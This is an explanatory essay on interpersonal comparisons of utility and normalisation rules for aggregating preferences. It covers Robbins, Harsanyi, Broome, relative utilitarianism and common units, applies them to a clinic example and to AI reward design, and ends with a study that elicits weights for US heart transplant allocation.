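Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if we can compare only differences in utility between people, the rule has to be a weighted sum of their utilities. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal. When two options tie, the rule can use other information to choose between them.

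If only utility levels can be compared between people, an aggregation rule can't make trade-offs. Suppose we know that managers under Fast are better off than anyone under Balanced, but not by how much. We could stretch the top of everyone's scale until the managers' 0.9 became 900, or squeeze it until it became 0.51, without changing who is better off than whom. The rule therefore can't depend on whether the managers' loss outweighs the patients' gain. It has to rank options by the utility of one person, or of one position such as the worst off or the second worst off. If it must treat everyone alike, it can only use a position. If it must also give worse-off people at least as much weight as better-off people, that position has to be the worst off, which gives maximin.

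List reports that a fixed zero also avoids the impossibility. If the zero is a worst state, the rule can be Kaneko and Nakamura's, which multiplies people's utility gains over that state.

Comparing both levels and differences of utility still doesn't show how well off people are in absolute terms, which many people care about. Roberts gives the example of a rule that ranks utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Changing the zero and unit of everyone's utility scale in the same way can turn the second pair into (9, 12) or (6, 18) while leaving the first at (10, 10), so the rule must rank all of these pairs equally. In each case, the second person gains twice what the first loses. Someone might accept this exchange when the first person drops from 10 to 9 but refuse it when they drop to 6. A rule based only on levels and differences can't distinguish these cases, or a society in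 poverty from one with unlimited riches. That requires an absolute standard, such as a poverty line.

### Robbins's challenge

These results show which comparisons each rule needs, but not whether anyone can make them. Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that science can't. He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that people value extra income less as their income rises. On this argument, a rich person values an extra pound less than a poor person does, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility. Robbins objected that how one person's valuation changes with income doesn't establish how two people's valuations compare.

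If two observers disagree about what A prefers, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. But asking won't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, since A and B may each insist that they get more. Examining their bodies doesn't help either, because a blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction." Robbins imagines a visitor from another civilisation who says that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one. We couldn't prove this claim wrong, even if we called it hateful.

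Robbins thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was a convention, defensible on grounds of convenience or morality but not as a scientific finding. He did not want governments to stop comparing people. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), a reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their differences "very slender".

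On this view, an AI developer can measure each group's trade-offs and calculate that Careful wins once the patients' weight is more than 4/3 of the managers'. But someone has to choose that weight and take responsibility for it, and the developer can't present it as a measurement.

### Imagining another person's life

Harsanyi thought interpersonal comparisons of utility could be factual. In a 1955 passage that List quotes, he argues that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". For people who differ, he proposes that we imagine being in their position with their tastes instead of our own.

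Harsanyi writes person i's utility as Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ), where Aᵢ is i's situation and Rᵢ lists the characteristics that explain i's tastes, such as genes, education and experience. The function V represents the laws of psychology, so it is the same for everyone. We know V only roughly and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but even a mistaken estimate is an estimate of a real quantity. Harsanyi admits that the method has limits, and that he might never be able to tell, for example, whether admirers of some obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

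A developer who agrees with Harsanyi could train a model to predict, on a single scale for everyone, how satisfied a person with given circumstances and characteristics would be. If the training data were satisfaction ratings, the developer would have to assume that two people who both answer 7 out of 10 are equally satisfied. List shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary however rich the evidence is, because the data would fit equally well if one person felt ten times as much and reported a tenth of it.

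If V rests only on preferences, there is a deeper problem, which Broome sets out in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993). Suppose your preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on your age t, so that your utility is

(t/100)·log c + (1 − t/100)·log e.

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, the formula gives 3.89 at age 50 and 4.01 at age 80. This doesn't show that you would be better off at 80, because dividing the formula by t/100 preserves your preferences at every age but makes the numbers fall from 7.78 to 5.02. Age is a cause of your preferences in this example, not one of the options, so the formula contains no information about whether you would rather be old. Similarly, V can represent the preferences of patients and of managers without showing which group is better off.

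One might try to fill the gap by asking people whether they would rather be a patient with a patient's tastes or a manager with a manager's tastes. Philosophers call the answers extended preferences. Harsanyi believed that everyone would have the same ones once the descriptions included all the causes of people's tastes. Broome disagrees. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, and expects an adviser to prefer the opposite. Neither has to be irrational or badly informed, because Broome's own values still shape his preferences when he imagines a life with different values.

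Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being, but concludes that the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences. He takes this as a reason to reject the view that all information about well-being comes from preferences. A developer who accepts this would need an account of what makes a life go well, perhaps including health and freedom from pain, and would have to measure those things. People disagree about such accounts, and Broome doubts that any of them could rank every pair of lives.

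### Whether extended preferences can be repaired

Greaves and Lederman's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) defends extended preferences, such as a preference for being someone else, against the objection that they make no sense. A man with delusions can believe that he is David Hume, and a sick woman can prefer being well even if she knows she will stay sick. So a person can also prefer being someone else while knowing this is impossible. But Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that people's extended preferences differ, and argue that these differences defeat any attempt to base comparisons of well-being on extended preferences.

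Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer Careful to Fast for themselves, but everyone would rather be Ann under Fast than Ben under Careful, and would rather be Ben under Fast than Ann under Careful. If we respect both people's preferences about their own lives and the unanimous preferences, the resulting ranking is circular. Ann under Careful is better off than Ann under Fast, who is better off than Ben under Careful, who is better off than Ben under Fast, who is better off than Ann under Careful.

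To avoid this, we could require that rational, informed people never rank a worse life above a better one. But then if two such people disagree about a pair of lives, neither life can be better than the other. In a large country, somebody will disagree about almost any pair. A single person who considers education a curse would prevent us from comparing an educated person with an uneducated one whose life is otherwise the same.

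If we instead require rational people to agree about everything, the theory becomes circular. A life is then better because rational people prefer it, and their preference is rational because it matches what is better. Greaves and Lederman suggest considering other approaches, such as the idea that people's desires simply have strengths that we can compare.

A developer could still ask a panel to compare being a patient under one policy with being a manager under another, but would then have to combine the panel's conflicting answers. *Aggregating Extended Preferences* shows that combining them leads to another problem like Arrow's. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, found that under a few mild conditions, any method for merging conflicting comparisons of levels and differences has to follow one person's comparisons. If the comparisons also use a meaningful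 zero, the method can instead multiply the panel members' figures, each raised to some power. So a developer should ask the panel how far each person is above an agreed standard, as well as who is better off and by how much.

### Value judgments and everyday judgments

Harsanyi disagreed with Robbins partly as a matter of degree. In 1955 he held that how much we know about the people involved determines whether welfare weights have an objective basis or express value judgments. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), Caradonna and Raines report a broad consensus that systematic comparisons need value judgments, but also propose a theory of common units based on preferences.

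List explains how a value judgment can make utilities comparable between people without being arbitrary. We choose two states, such as severe deprivation and having every need met, and decide that each counts the same for everyone. If the clinic assigns these states utilities of 0 and 1, it can find the utilities in between with the usual gambles. If going from the hopeless policy to the perfect one is worth 0.2 on this scale to a patient and 0.01 to a manager, the patients' original utilities count 20 times as much as the managers', and Careful wins easily. The gambles provide evidence about preferences, and the only value judgment is that each end of the scale counts the same for everyone. A developer can publish that judgment so that stakeholders can dispute it.

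Another response is that our ordinary comparisons are good enough for most purposes. Greaves and Lederman mention a man who gives $5 so that a child in a malarial region can have a mosquito net. Hardly anyone doubts that the child's expected gain is larger than the man's loss. Harsanyi thought philosophers and economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. We judge these from people's faces, voices and circumstances, and few decisions depend on hard cases such as pleasure in abstract art.

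*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models such judgments as an incomplete ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. A developer could similarly use a range of weights instead of a single weight. If everyone involved agrees that a unit of the patients' utility is worth between 2 and 50 units of the managers', Careful beats Fast throughout the range, so the clinic doesn't need a more precise weight. If the range runs from 1 to 3, it includes the turning point of 4/3, and the clinic has to find another way to decide.

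A rough comparison seems most practical when the options are few and very different. It is less helpful for training, since an optimiser needs a score for every output and must often choose between options that a rough comparison can't rank. Developers may also compare people's utilities without meaning to, for example by using a Bradley–Terry reward model, which takes its unit from how consistently people choose.

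### Extreme intensity and adaptation to deprivation

Suppose one patient says that everything, from a short wait to a serious illness, matters a thousand times as much to them as to anyone else. Multiplying all their utilities by 1,000 doesn't change any of their choices, so their choices between gambles can't confirm or refute the claim. If it is true, the patient is a utility monster, and maximizing an equal-weight sum of utilities means running the clinic almost entirely for their benefit.

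Robbins would treat this claim the same way as the visitor's claim about his caste, and a developer could adopt a convention of ignoring it. Harsanyi would reject it if the patient otherwise behaved like everyone else. But if the patient had a nerve disorder that made every pain worse, Harsanyi's V should reflect this, and so should a theory of well-being that counts pain directly. A panel might disagree about how bad the disorder is. Most people would probably accept that some people suffer several times as much as others in the same situation, but not a thousand times as much.

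With List's fixed states, everyone's scale has the same length, so the thousandfold difference disappears whether or not it was real. This stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it can also give too little weight to someone with the nerve disorder. A patient who finds waiting unusually bad compared with other things in their own life would still show this in gambles by accepting larger risks to avoid it.

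Someone could also accept that the patient's gains are enormous and still object to sacrificing everyone else. This is an objection to adding utilities, so better measurement wouldn't resolve it.

Suppose another patient has had poor care for so long that they no longer expect anything better. They say they are content and that shorter waits would make little difference. A sum based on these reports gives them little weight because their gains look small. Maximin may overlook them too, because they don't appear badly off.

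Harsanyi's method has trouble here because it requires us to imagine having the patient's characteristics, including low expectations. Everyday judgment can fail for a similar reason, since we usually rely on cheerful remarks and high ratings, and adaptation changes both. Robbins's convention of equal capacity for satisfaction does better because it lets a developer give the patient normal weight despite the patient's reports.

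Broome's distinction between causes and objects of preference explains what is wrong with the reports. In another of his examples, whisky is addictive, and a drinker's utility today equals the amount of whisky drunk yesterday times the amount drunk today, plus the amount of bread eaten today. Drinking more whisky yesterday raises this number, but that doesn't show it was good for the drinker. Likewise, if satisfaction scores rise because users have got used to a worse service, the developer shouldn't count the rise as an improvement.

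Extended preferences lead to conflicting answers. Most people would rather not be the patient, and many would want better care if they were. But if the patient is truly indifferent to better care, a theory that equates well-being with satisfied preferences implies that better care would not benefit them. Greaves and Lederman allow such a theory to correct for missing information, which helps if the patient doesn't know that faster care exists, but not if years of poor care have changed what the patient values.

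Fixing deprivation at 0 for everyone handles this patient best, because the patient's low expectations no longer raise their utility level. But if the developer defines deprivation by what people own, a contented monk also gets 0. List allows the reference states to differ between people, which would solve the problem for the monk, but the developer would then have to decide whose low expectations to respect.

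## Normalisation rules and common units of utility

A group that can't agree on reference states like List's can still put everyone on one scale by applying the same formula to each person's utilities. The formula might rescale everyone's utilities to the same range or the same spread, or measure them all in dollars. None of these methods requires anyone to judge how another person feels. But the formulas produce different welfare weights, so choosing one determines whose preferences count for more. Developers face a similar choice when they combine several rewards in training.

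### From the worst option to the best

The best-known formula, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adds them across people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that it is the only rule for preferences over lotteries that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. They mainly relax Arrow's independence condition, so that the group's ranking can respond to the intensity of people's preferences.

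Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine observing a planner who already maximises some weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose the planner moves one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst option to her best. How many points must move from Ben's best option to his worst for the planner to be indifferent to the whole change? Three conditions force the answer to be exactly one:

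- **Separability.** The rate of exchange between Ann and Ben depends only on their own preferences, so the planner can't give Ann extra weight because everyone else disagrees with her.
- **Invariance.** Some options are redundant, because everyone considers them as good as a lottery over the others. If people change their minds only about which lottery that is, the rate stays the same. This stops the planner from giving less weight to people with bad taste.
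- **Anonymity.** The planner treats everyone alike.

The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover the clinic, but the clinic can still use the formula.

The formula also extends to people with different beliefs. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) derives a rule that averages people's probabilities and adds their 0-to-1 utilities. For Alice and Bob's cake, the average probability of red is 50%. An even split then scores 1.33 and their bet on the colour scores 1, so the rule ranks the split above the bet, even though both of them want the bet.

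### The list of options

If utilities are scaled over the three policies, the clinic's totals are equal, which is the result that violated Keeney's condition B3. Suppose someone adds the hopeless policy to the list, although nobody would choose it.

| Policy | Patients, three policies | Managers, three policies | Sum | Patients, four policies | Managers, four policies | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
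| Fast | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |

Fast now wins because the addition widens the patients' range by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, but the managers' by only an eighth, from 0.8 to 0.9. Patients therefore lose more weight when the formula rescales both ranges to 1. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow saw this problem in 1951. Their measure scales utilities using only the options where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. It would ignore the hopeless policy, so the clinic's tie would remain.

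With only two options, the formula becomes a majority vote, because everyone who has a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives an example of how bad the result can be. Four children in a kindergarten get 1,001 toys each under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child has a fatal illness and is cured only under y. If utilities are scaled over these two options, x wins by four to one, because one extra toy moves a child's scaled utility from 0 to 1, just as the cure does.

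The remedy is to fix the range in advance, over every possible option instead of just the available ones. If the list includes options in which each of the other four children dies, one toy takes up a tiny part of the scale and y wins. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives both versions of the formula from Arrow-like conditions. Removing an option can change the ranking of the rest if the scale covers only the available options, but a scale over all possible options allows preferences about unavailable ones to affect the choice.

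Fixing the range also prevents cycles. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the group rescales utilities separately for each pair, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two votes to one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that every formula of this general type can produce such cycles if people apply it to each decision separately.

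But somebody has to decide which policies count as possible, and a planner who can choose that list can determine which policy wins. If the clinic's range runs from the hopeless policy to the perfect one, the utilities return to their original values and Fast wins. If the clinic also includes the disaster from the Nash product example, at −9 for patients and 0 for managers, the patients' range becomes ten times as long, so their preferences between the three real policies count a tenth as much.

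### Equal variance

Amartya Sen objected that setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 is no fairer than some other formulas. One alternative sets the worst option to 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1. Aziz (2019) writes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that scaling utilities to add up to 1 is standard in computational social choice, which studies algorithms for voting and for dividing goods. A designer who merges people's attribute weights could likewise scale each person's weight vector to the same length.

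Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for the formula that gives everyone an equal say. They favour scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from that person's mean utility. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the same mathematics applies to a group of people.

Suppose there are ten options. Ann dislikes one and is indifferent between the other nine, while Ben likes five and dislikes five. On the 0-to-1 scale, the gap between a liked and a disliked option is 1 for both. Ben prefers one option to the other in 25 of the 45 possible pairs and Ann in only 9, so Ben has more influence overall. Equalising the variance of their utilities makes Ann's gap five thirds as large as Ben's, which partly offsets her having preferences in fewer pairs.

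Cotton-Barratt and colleagues formalise equal say in two ways. With suitable further assumptions, the first can lead to equal variance, the 0-to-1 scale or a third formula. The second can lead to equal variance or to equalising the average difference between two options. Only equal variance follows from both, which they offer as a tentative argument for it.

The formula's main failure is that its result depends on how we count options. With the hopeless policy on the list, equalising the variance gives Fast 3.19, Balanced 3.05 and Careful 2.92. If the clinic lists Fast twice, the scores become 3.07, 3.10 and 3.12, so Careful wins. The second copy of Fast increases the spread of the managers' utilities and reduces the spread of the patients', which moves weight from managers to patients. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that copies have no effect on the 0-to-1 scale. Sensitivity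 to copies matters for a language model because two responses that differ by a comma could count as one option or two.

Irrelevant distinctions cause a similar problem. Suppose half the clinic's cases are injuries and half are infections, and each can be handled in two ways. Patients care only about injuries, managers care only about infections, and the two groups have equal weight. If the clinic then allows injuries to be handled differently in odd and even weeks, a distinction nobody cares about, its list of plans grows from four to eight. The added plans mix the two ways of handling injuries, so the patients' utilities bunch together and the formula raises the patients' weight by 41%, even though the range of their utilities stays the same.

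Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would average the variance over all possible decisions, weighting each by its prior probability. For a chatbot, the developer could estimate these probabilities from the prompts that users send, but would still need a way to count the possible responses to each prompt.

### Money and other shared goods

A group can also measure everyone's utility in units of a good they all value. If the good is money, each person's utility is rescaled so that an extra dollar adds 1. Suppose that, before rescaling, a dollar adds 0.001 to the patients' utility and 0.0005 to the managers'. Moving from Fast to Careful is then worth $600 to patients and costs managers $1,600, so the clinic keeps Fast. A dollar could add less to the managers' utility entirely because they are richer.

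Economists use this scale when they add up consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* gives an example in which a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government bans separate prices, everyone pays $30. The students' surplus falls from $10,000 to $2,500 and the adults' rises from $61,250 to $80,000, so the ban raises the total. But if we divide each group's surplus by the most it could get, which is its surplus at a price equal to the cost of production, the students fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults rise from 0.25 to 0.33. On this measure, if the groups are the same size, the ban does more harm than good.

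The comparison also depends on which good serves as the common unit. Suppose Ann would pay $30 for an hour of free time and Ben would pay $5. One option gives Ann an hour of free time and the other gives Ben $20. Ann's option is better in dollars, by 30 to 20, but Ben's is better in hours, by 4 to 1, because $20 is worth four hours to him.

A discussion below *Intertheoretic utility comparison* raises two more problems with using money as the common unit. First, someone who hardly cares about money gets enormous weight on everything else, because a dollar gives them very little utility. Measuring utility by a broad basket of resources would help. Second, people may value each dollar more as they have less money. If a system keeps recalculating the weights as it hands out resources, a person who receives less gets a lower weight, so they receive less again and can end up with nothing.

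### Gains from exaggeration

As under the Nash product, people gain nothing by multiplying all their reported utilities by the same number, but they can still gain by distorting some utilities more than others. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no formula can prevent all such lies if it always follows unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide every outcome.

On the 0-to-1 scale, where 0 is fixed at a hopeless policy and 1 at a perfect one, Careful beats Fast by 1.1 to 0.9 if the patients claim that Careful is perfect and that Fast and Balanced are hopeless. If the managers respond by exaggerating for Fast in the same way, the two policies tie. When everyone exaggerates fully, every report consists of zeros and ones, and the formula becomes approval voting, in which people mark the options they accept.

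Exaggeration doesn't always do much harm. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies people who divide several goods using the 0-to-1 formula and choose which utility functions to report. One stable outcome is the division that a version of a competitive market would produce if everyone started with the same income and acted on their true preferences. Under some conditions, all stable outcomes in which people don't randomise their reports are of this kind.

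Equalising the variance discourages extreme reports, because they increase a person's spread and so reduce their weight. This can make honesty the best strategy when people don't know what others will report. People who do know can exaggerate the differences between the options that could win. With the hopeless policy on the list, the patients' gap between Careful and Fast is 1.98 if they report honestly, less than the managers' 2.25. If the patients claim that every policy except Careful is worthless, their gap rises to 2.31 and Careful wins.

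When utility is measured in money, people can exaggerate their preferences by overstating what they would pay. Making them pay what they offer discourages this but also gives richer people more influence.

### A good that measures everyone's utility

Caradonna and Raines proposed a more general theory in August 2026. They look for something outside people's preferences that can measure everyone's utility in the same unit, as money does in the simplest cases.

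The starting point is a transfer, a rule for adding a set amount of some good to any state of society. Adding nothing must leave the state unchanged, and adding two units and then three must have the same result as adding five. The good can be abstract. For example, a unit could be a fixed percentage increase in everything people consume, or a small amount of probability moved from a bad prize to a good one.

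Write φₜ(x) for the state x with t units added. The good is a unit for a person's utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every amount t that can be added. Each unit then raises the person's utility by exactly 1, however well off they already are. If the same good passes this test for everyone, Caradonna and Raines call the utilities interpersonally comparable.

The test can start from preferences instead of a given utility function. A good can serve as a person's unit if they always prefer more of it and adding the same amount to two states never changes which state they prefer. Choosing such a good fixes the person's utility function except for its zero point.

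A common unit therefore has to be something everyone wants. If the clinic can choose only between Fast, Careful, Balanced and lotteries over them, there is no common unit, because any change that helps patients hurts managers. If the hopeless and perfect policies are also possible, the unit can be a shift of one percentage point of probability from the hopeless policy to the perfect one, which raises both groups' utilities by 0.01.

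Even money can fail to provide a common unit. Caradonna and Raines consider three households and two taxes that raise the same revenue, one on each of two goods. Suppose we measure each household's welfare by the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is. The total loss is then 1.55 under the first tax and 1.31 under the second, so the second looks better. But these income figures have no common unit. Their logarithms do have one, which is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. In this unit the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, so the first tax looks better. The ranking reverses because the first tax falls mainly on a household with twice the income of the others, and that household's losses count for more in money than in percentages.

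Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must add people's utilities with equal weights if the planner compares people only by their utility differences in a common unit, ranks two states using only people's utilities in those states, respects unanimity in Harsanyi's sense and treats everyone alike. D'Aspremont and Gevers had already reached this result by assuming that utility differences were comparable, and Caradonna and Raines's theory gives a reason for that assumption. The theory also addresses a doubt raised by Arrow, who told an interviewer that he would like to be a utilitarian but didn't know where the utilities came from.

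### Harsanyi and Nash in different units

Caradonna and Raines apply the theory to lotteries over amounts of money, where everyone prefers larger prizes. Several familiar rules are plain sums of utility, each in a different unit.

| What one unit of the good does | Utilities in that unit | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a fixed amount of probability between prizes in a way that everyone welcomes | Each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, divided by their gain from the move | Harsanyi's weighted sum |
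| Moves a fixed amount of probability from the worst prize to the best | Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities with equal ranges | Relative utilitarianism |
| Raises the chance of every prize except the worst by the same percentage | The logarithm of each person's utility, with the worst prize at 0 | Nash product |

For the Nash product, suppose the chance of every prize except the worst rises by 10%, and the chance of the worst falls correspondingly. Everyone's expected utility, measured from the worst prize, then rises by 10%. This adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's utility, so the logarithms pass the test. Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as the product.

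Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open because many moves of probability can serve as the unit (first row). At the clinic, moving probability from the hopeless policy to Fast helps managers 4.5 times as much as it helps patients. If each such move counts as one unit for both groups, patients get 4.5 times the managers' weight and Careful wins. If the unit is a move from the hopeless policy to Careful, patients get an eighth of the managers' weight and Fast wins. Both units satisfy the theory, and nothing in the two groups' preferences favours one over the other.

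Caradonna and Raines also prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, which requires at least as many people as prizes, the only common units are moves of probability, moves away from the worst prize and mixtures of the two. Many of the mixtures lead to a sum of terms log(v + c), where v is a person's utility measured from the worst prize and c is a positive constant for that person. This sum ranks lotteries almost like the Nash product when the constants are tiny, and almost like a weighted sum of utilities when they are large.

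This partly answers the objection to Harsanyi that the cubes of people's utilities would rank lotteries just as well. In a sufficiently varied group the cubes have no common unit, so a planner who wants a common unit must use the utilities themselves, their logarithms or one of the mixtures. The theory doesn't imply that any of these measures how satisfied people feel.

It also allows rules that few people would call fair. One permitted mixture shrinks each person's shortfall from the best prize by the same percentage. The planner must then minimise the product of the shortfalls. At the clinic, with the perfect policy as the best prize, the products are 0.08 for Fast, 0.18 for Careful and 0.25 for Balanced. This unit therefore ranks Balanced last, although the Nash product ranks it first. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations.

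The results for lotteries also depend on everyone having the same worst prize, which is reasonable for money but often not for an AI system's behaviour. One user may consider a refusal the worst answer to a question about explosives, while another considers it the best. The developer then has to look for some other change that all users would welcome, such as quicker answers or a lower price. Such a change can serve as a unit only if it passes the test for everyone, and the users who care least about the chosen one get the most weight.

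## An elicited objective for heart transplant allocation

Anyone who averages several people's attribute weights has to choose a normalisation rule. Zilberstein and colleagues had to choose one in October 2026, when they combined the preferences of 26 people into a single utility function for the American heart transplant system. They then trained a neural network that allocates hearts to maximise that function. Because the project covers every step from the first question to a finished policy, we can trace how each choice affected the result.

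### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs in the United States, has been moving towards continuous distribution. Each candidate gets points for attributes such as medical urgency and distance from the donor, and the candidate with the most points has the highest priority. To help set the weight of each attribute, OPTN asked people which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more when prioritising a patient.

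Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list might give urgency a heavy weight. Whether favouring urgent patients would reduce those deaths, and how many years of life would be lost because the sickest patients may die soon after surgery, are factual questions about the whole system. A simulation can estimate these effects better than a survey participant can. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the results of whole policies and used a computer to determine which patients to favour.

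Clinical experts helped choose the six objectives. Three measure the system's general performance: the years of life gained from each donor heart, the one-year survival of listed patients who don't get a transplant, and the share of patients who get one within a year. Two measure fairness through the transplant rates for patients from poor communities and for patients who are hard to match because they have blood type O or antibodies against more than half of donors. The last is the distance hearts travel, which should be short because a heart survives for less than four hours outside the body.

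In one comparison, option B gained 10.4 years per heart, against 9.7 under option A, and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it led to 95 fewer transplants a year and a lower rate for patients from poor communities, 57.2% against 62.6%. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

Questions about totals leave out some things people may care about. For example, OPTN's score for lung patients gives extra points to anyone who donated an organ while alive. Someone who thinks past donors have earned priority can't express this through any of the six objectives.

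### How the program chooses its questions

The program assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum, because learning an arbitrary utility function could take an exponential number of questions. It starts with the cutting-plane method, which rules out some weights after each answer, as the questions about Fast and Careful did at the clinic. The two outcomes in each question differ in the direction where the weights are still most uncertain, so either answer rules out a large part of the remaining weights. To allow for small mistakes, the program keeps weights that contradict an answer by no more than 0.01.

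This method works quickly at first but can stall, and nobody has proved a limit on how many questions it needs. If the program hasn't found the weights precisely enough after 30 questions, it therefore switches to a second method, called sieving.

Each outcome in the questionnaire has six scores between 0 and 1 whose squares add up to 1, so an outcome can only do better on one objective by doing worse on another. Among all such outcomes, a person's favourite is the one whose scores are proportional to their weights. Sieving uses this property, since the program can find a person's weights by finding their favourite outcome.

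The method starts with a grid of millions of outcomes and discards those that can't be the favourite given the person's earlier answers. It then draws a small random sample, and the person compares pairs until the whole sample can be ranked. The ranking rules out many outcomes that the person has never seen. For instance, someone with a weighted-sum utility who prefers A to B must also prefer A to any outcome beyond B on the line from A through B. In theory, each round eliminates at least half of the remaining outcomes on average, which limits the expected number of questions.

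The guarantee holds only if the answers are consistent. In simulations with random errors in the answers, the combined method had 30% less error than a rival method that needs about as many questions. But with the largest random errors tested, the estimated weights could still be almost 0.35 from the true ones, compared with a target of 0.05.

### What the participants wanted

The 26 participants answered an average of 39.8 questions each, from a low of 17 to a high of 74. Each then answered ten more, chosen at random, to test the weights the program had learned. The weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call".

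Accuracy rises to 91.2% with a tolerance of 0.1, where a wrong prediction counts as right if the two options' predicted utilities differ by no more than 0.1. Part of this rise is automatic, because the model can't be wrong on such close pairs, whichever option the person picks. Still, the rise shows that most of the errors were on pairs with similar predicted utilities.

| Objective | Range, worst to best | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
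|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average distance per heart | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

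Over these ranges, the mean weights imply that an extra year of life per heart is worth about four percentage points of waiting-list survival, or 540 miles of travel. The standard deviations are large, so participants disagreed considerably about the weights. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which suggests that a few participants cared a great deal about this group and most cared little.

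To check whether a weighted sum was too simple, Zilberstein and colleagues also had language models predict the test answers. The models were given a participant's earlier choices and written explanations, so they could have picked up preferences that no weighted sum captures, such as a refusal to accept survival below some threshold. Only 13 participants had written explanations. For them, the weighted sum predicted 82.3% of answers correctly and the best language model 79.2%, even though that model was also given the weighted sum's prediction.

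The gap is only four of 130 answers, which is reasonable evidence that the weighted sum predicts these choices adequately. But people's preferences could still have a structure that the language models failed to find. The questions also involved no gambles, so they don't test whether the sum works for uncertain outcomes.

### The optimised policy

To turn the mean weights into a policy, the researchers took the records of donors and patients from January to March 2019 and computed the allocation that would have scored best, given full knowledge of who would arrive and when. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without knowing about future arrivals. When a heart becomes available, the network adjusts each patient's predicted gain in years of life to account for the other objectives.

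The researchers tested the policy in a simulation based on the records from April to December 2019 and compared it with three others. The first is current US policy, which sorts adult patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, and ranks patients within each tier by waiting time. The second is a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life. The third is the hindsight optimum, the best allocation possible with knowledge of the future.

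| | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
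| Average miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The optimised policy beats current policy on everything except distance, with hearts travelling 121 miles further on average. This result hardly depends on the elicited weights. Even someone who cared only about years of life and distance would have to give distance about 2.7 times as much weight to prefer current policy.

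The shares in the last row are less informative than they look, because the ratio of two utilities depends on where the zero is. In the questionnaire, 1,000 miles of travel scored 0 and no travel scored 1, but in the simulation they apparently scored −1 and 0, since these values reproduce the published utilities. Using the questionnaire's scale would add 0.04 to every policy's utility and raise the current policy's share from 0.66 to 0.69 without any change in the policies.

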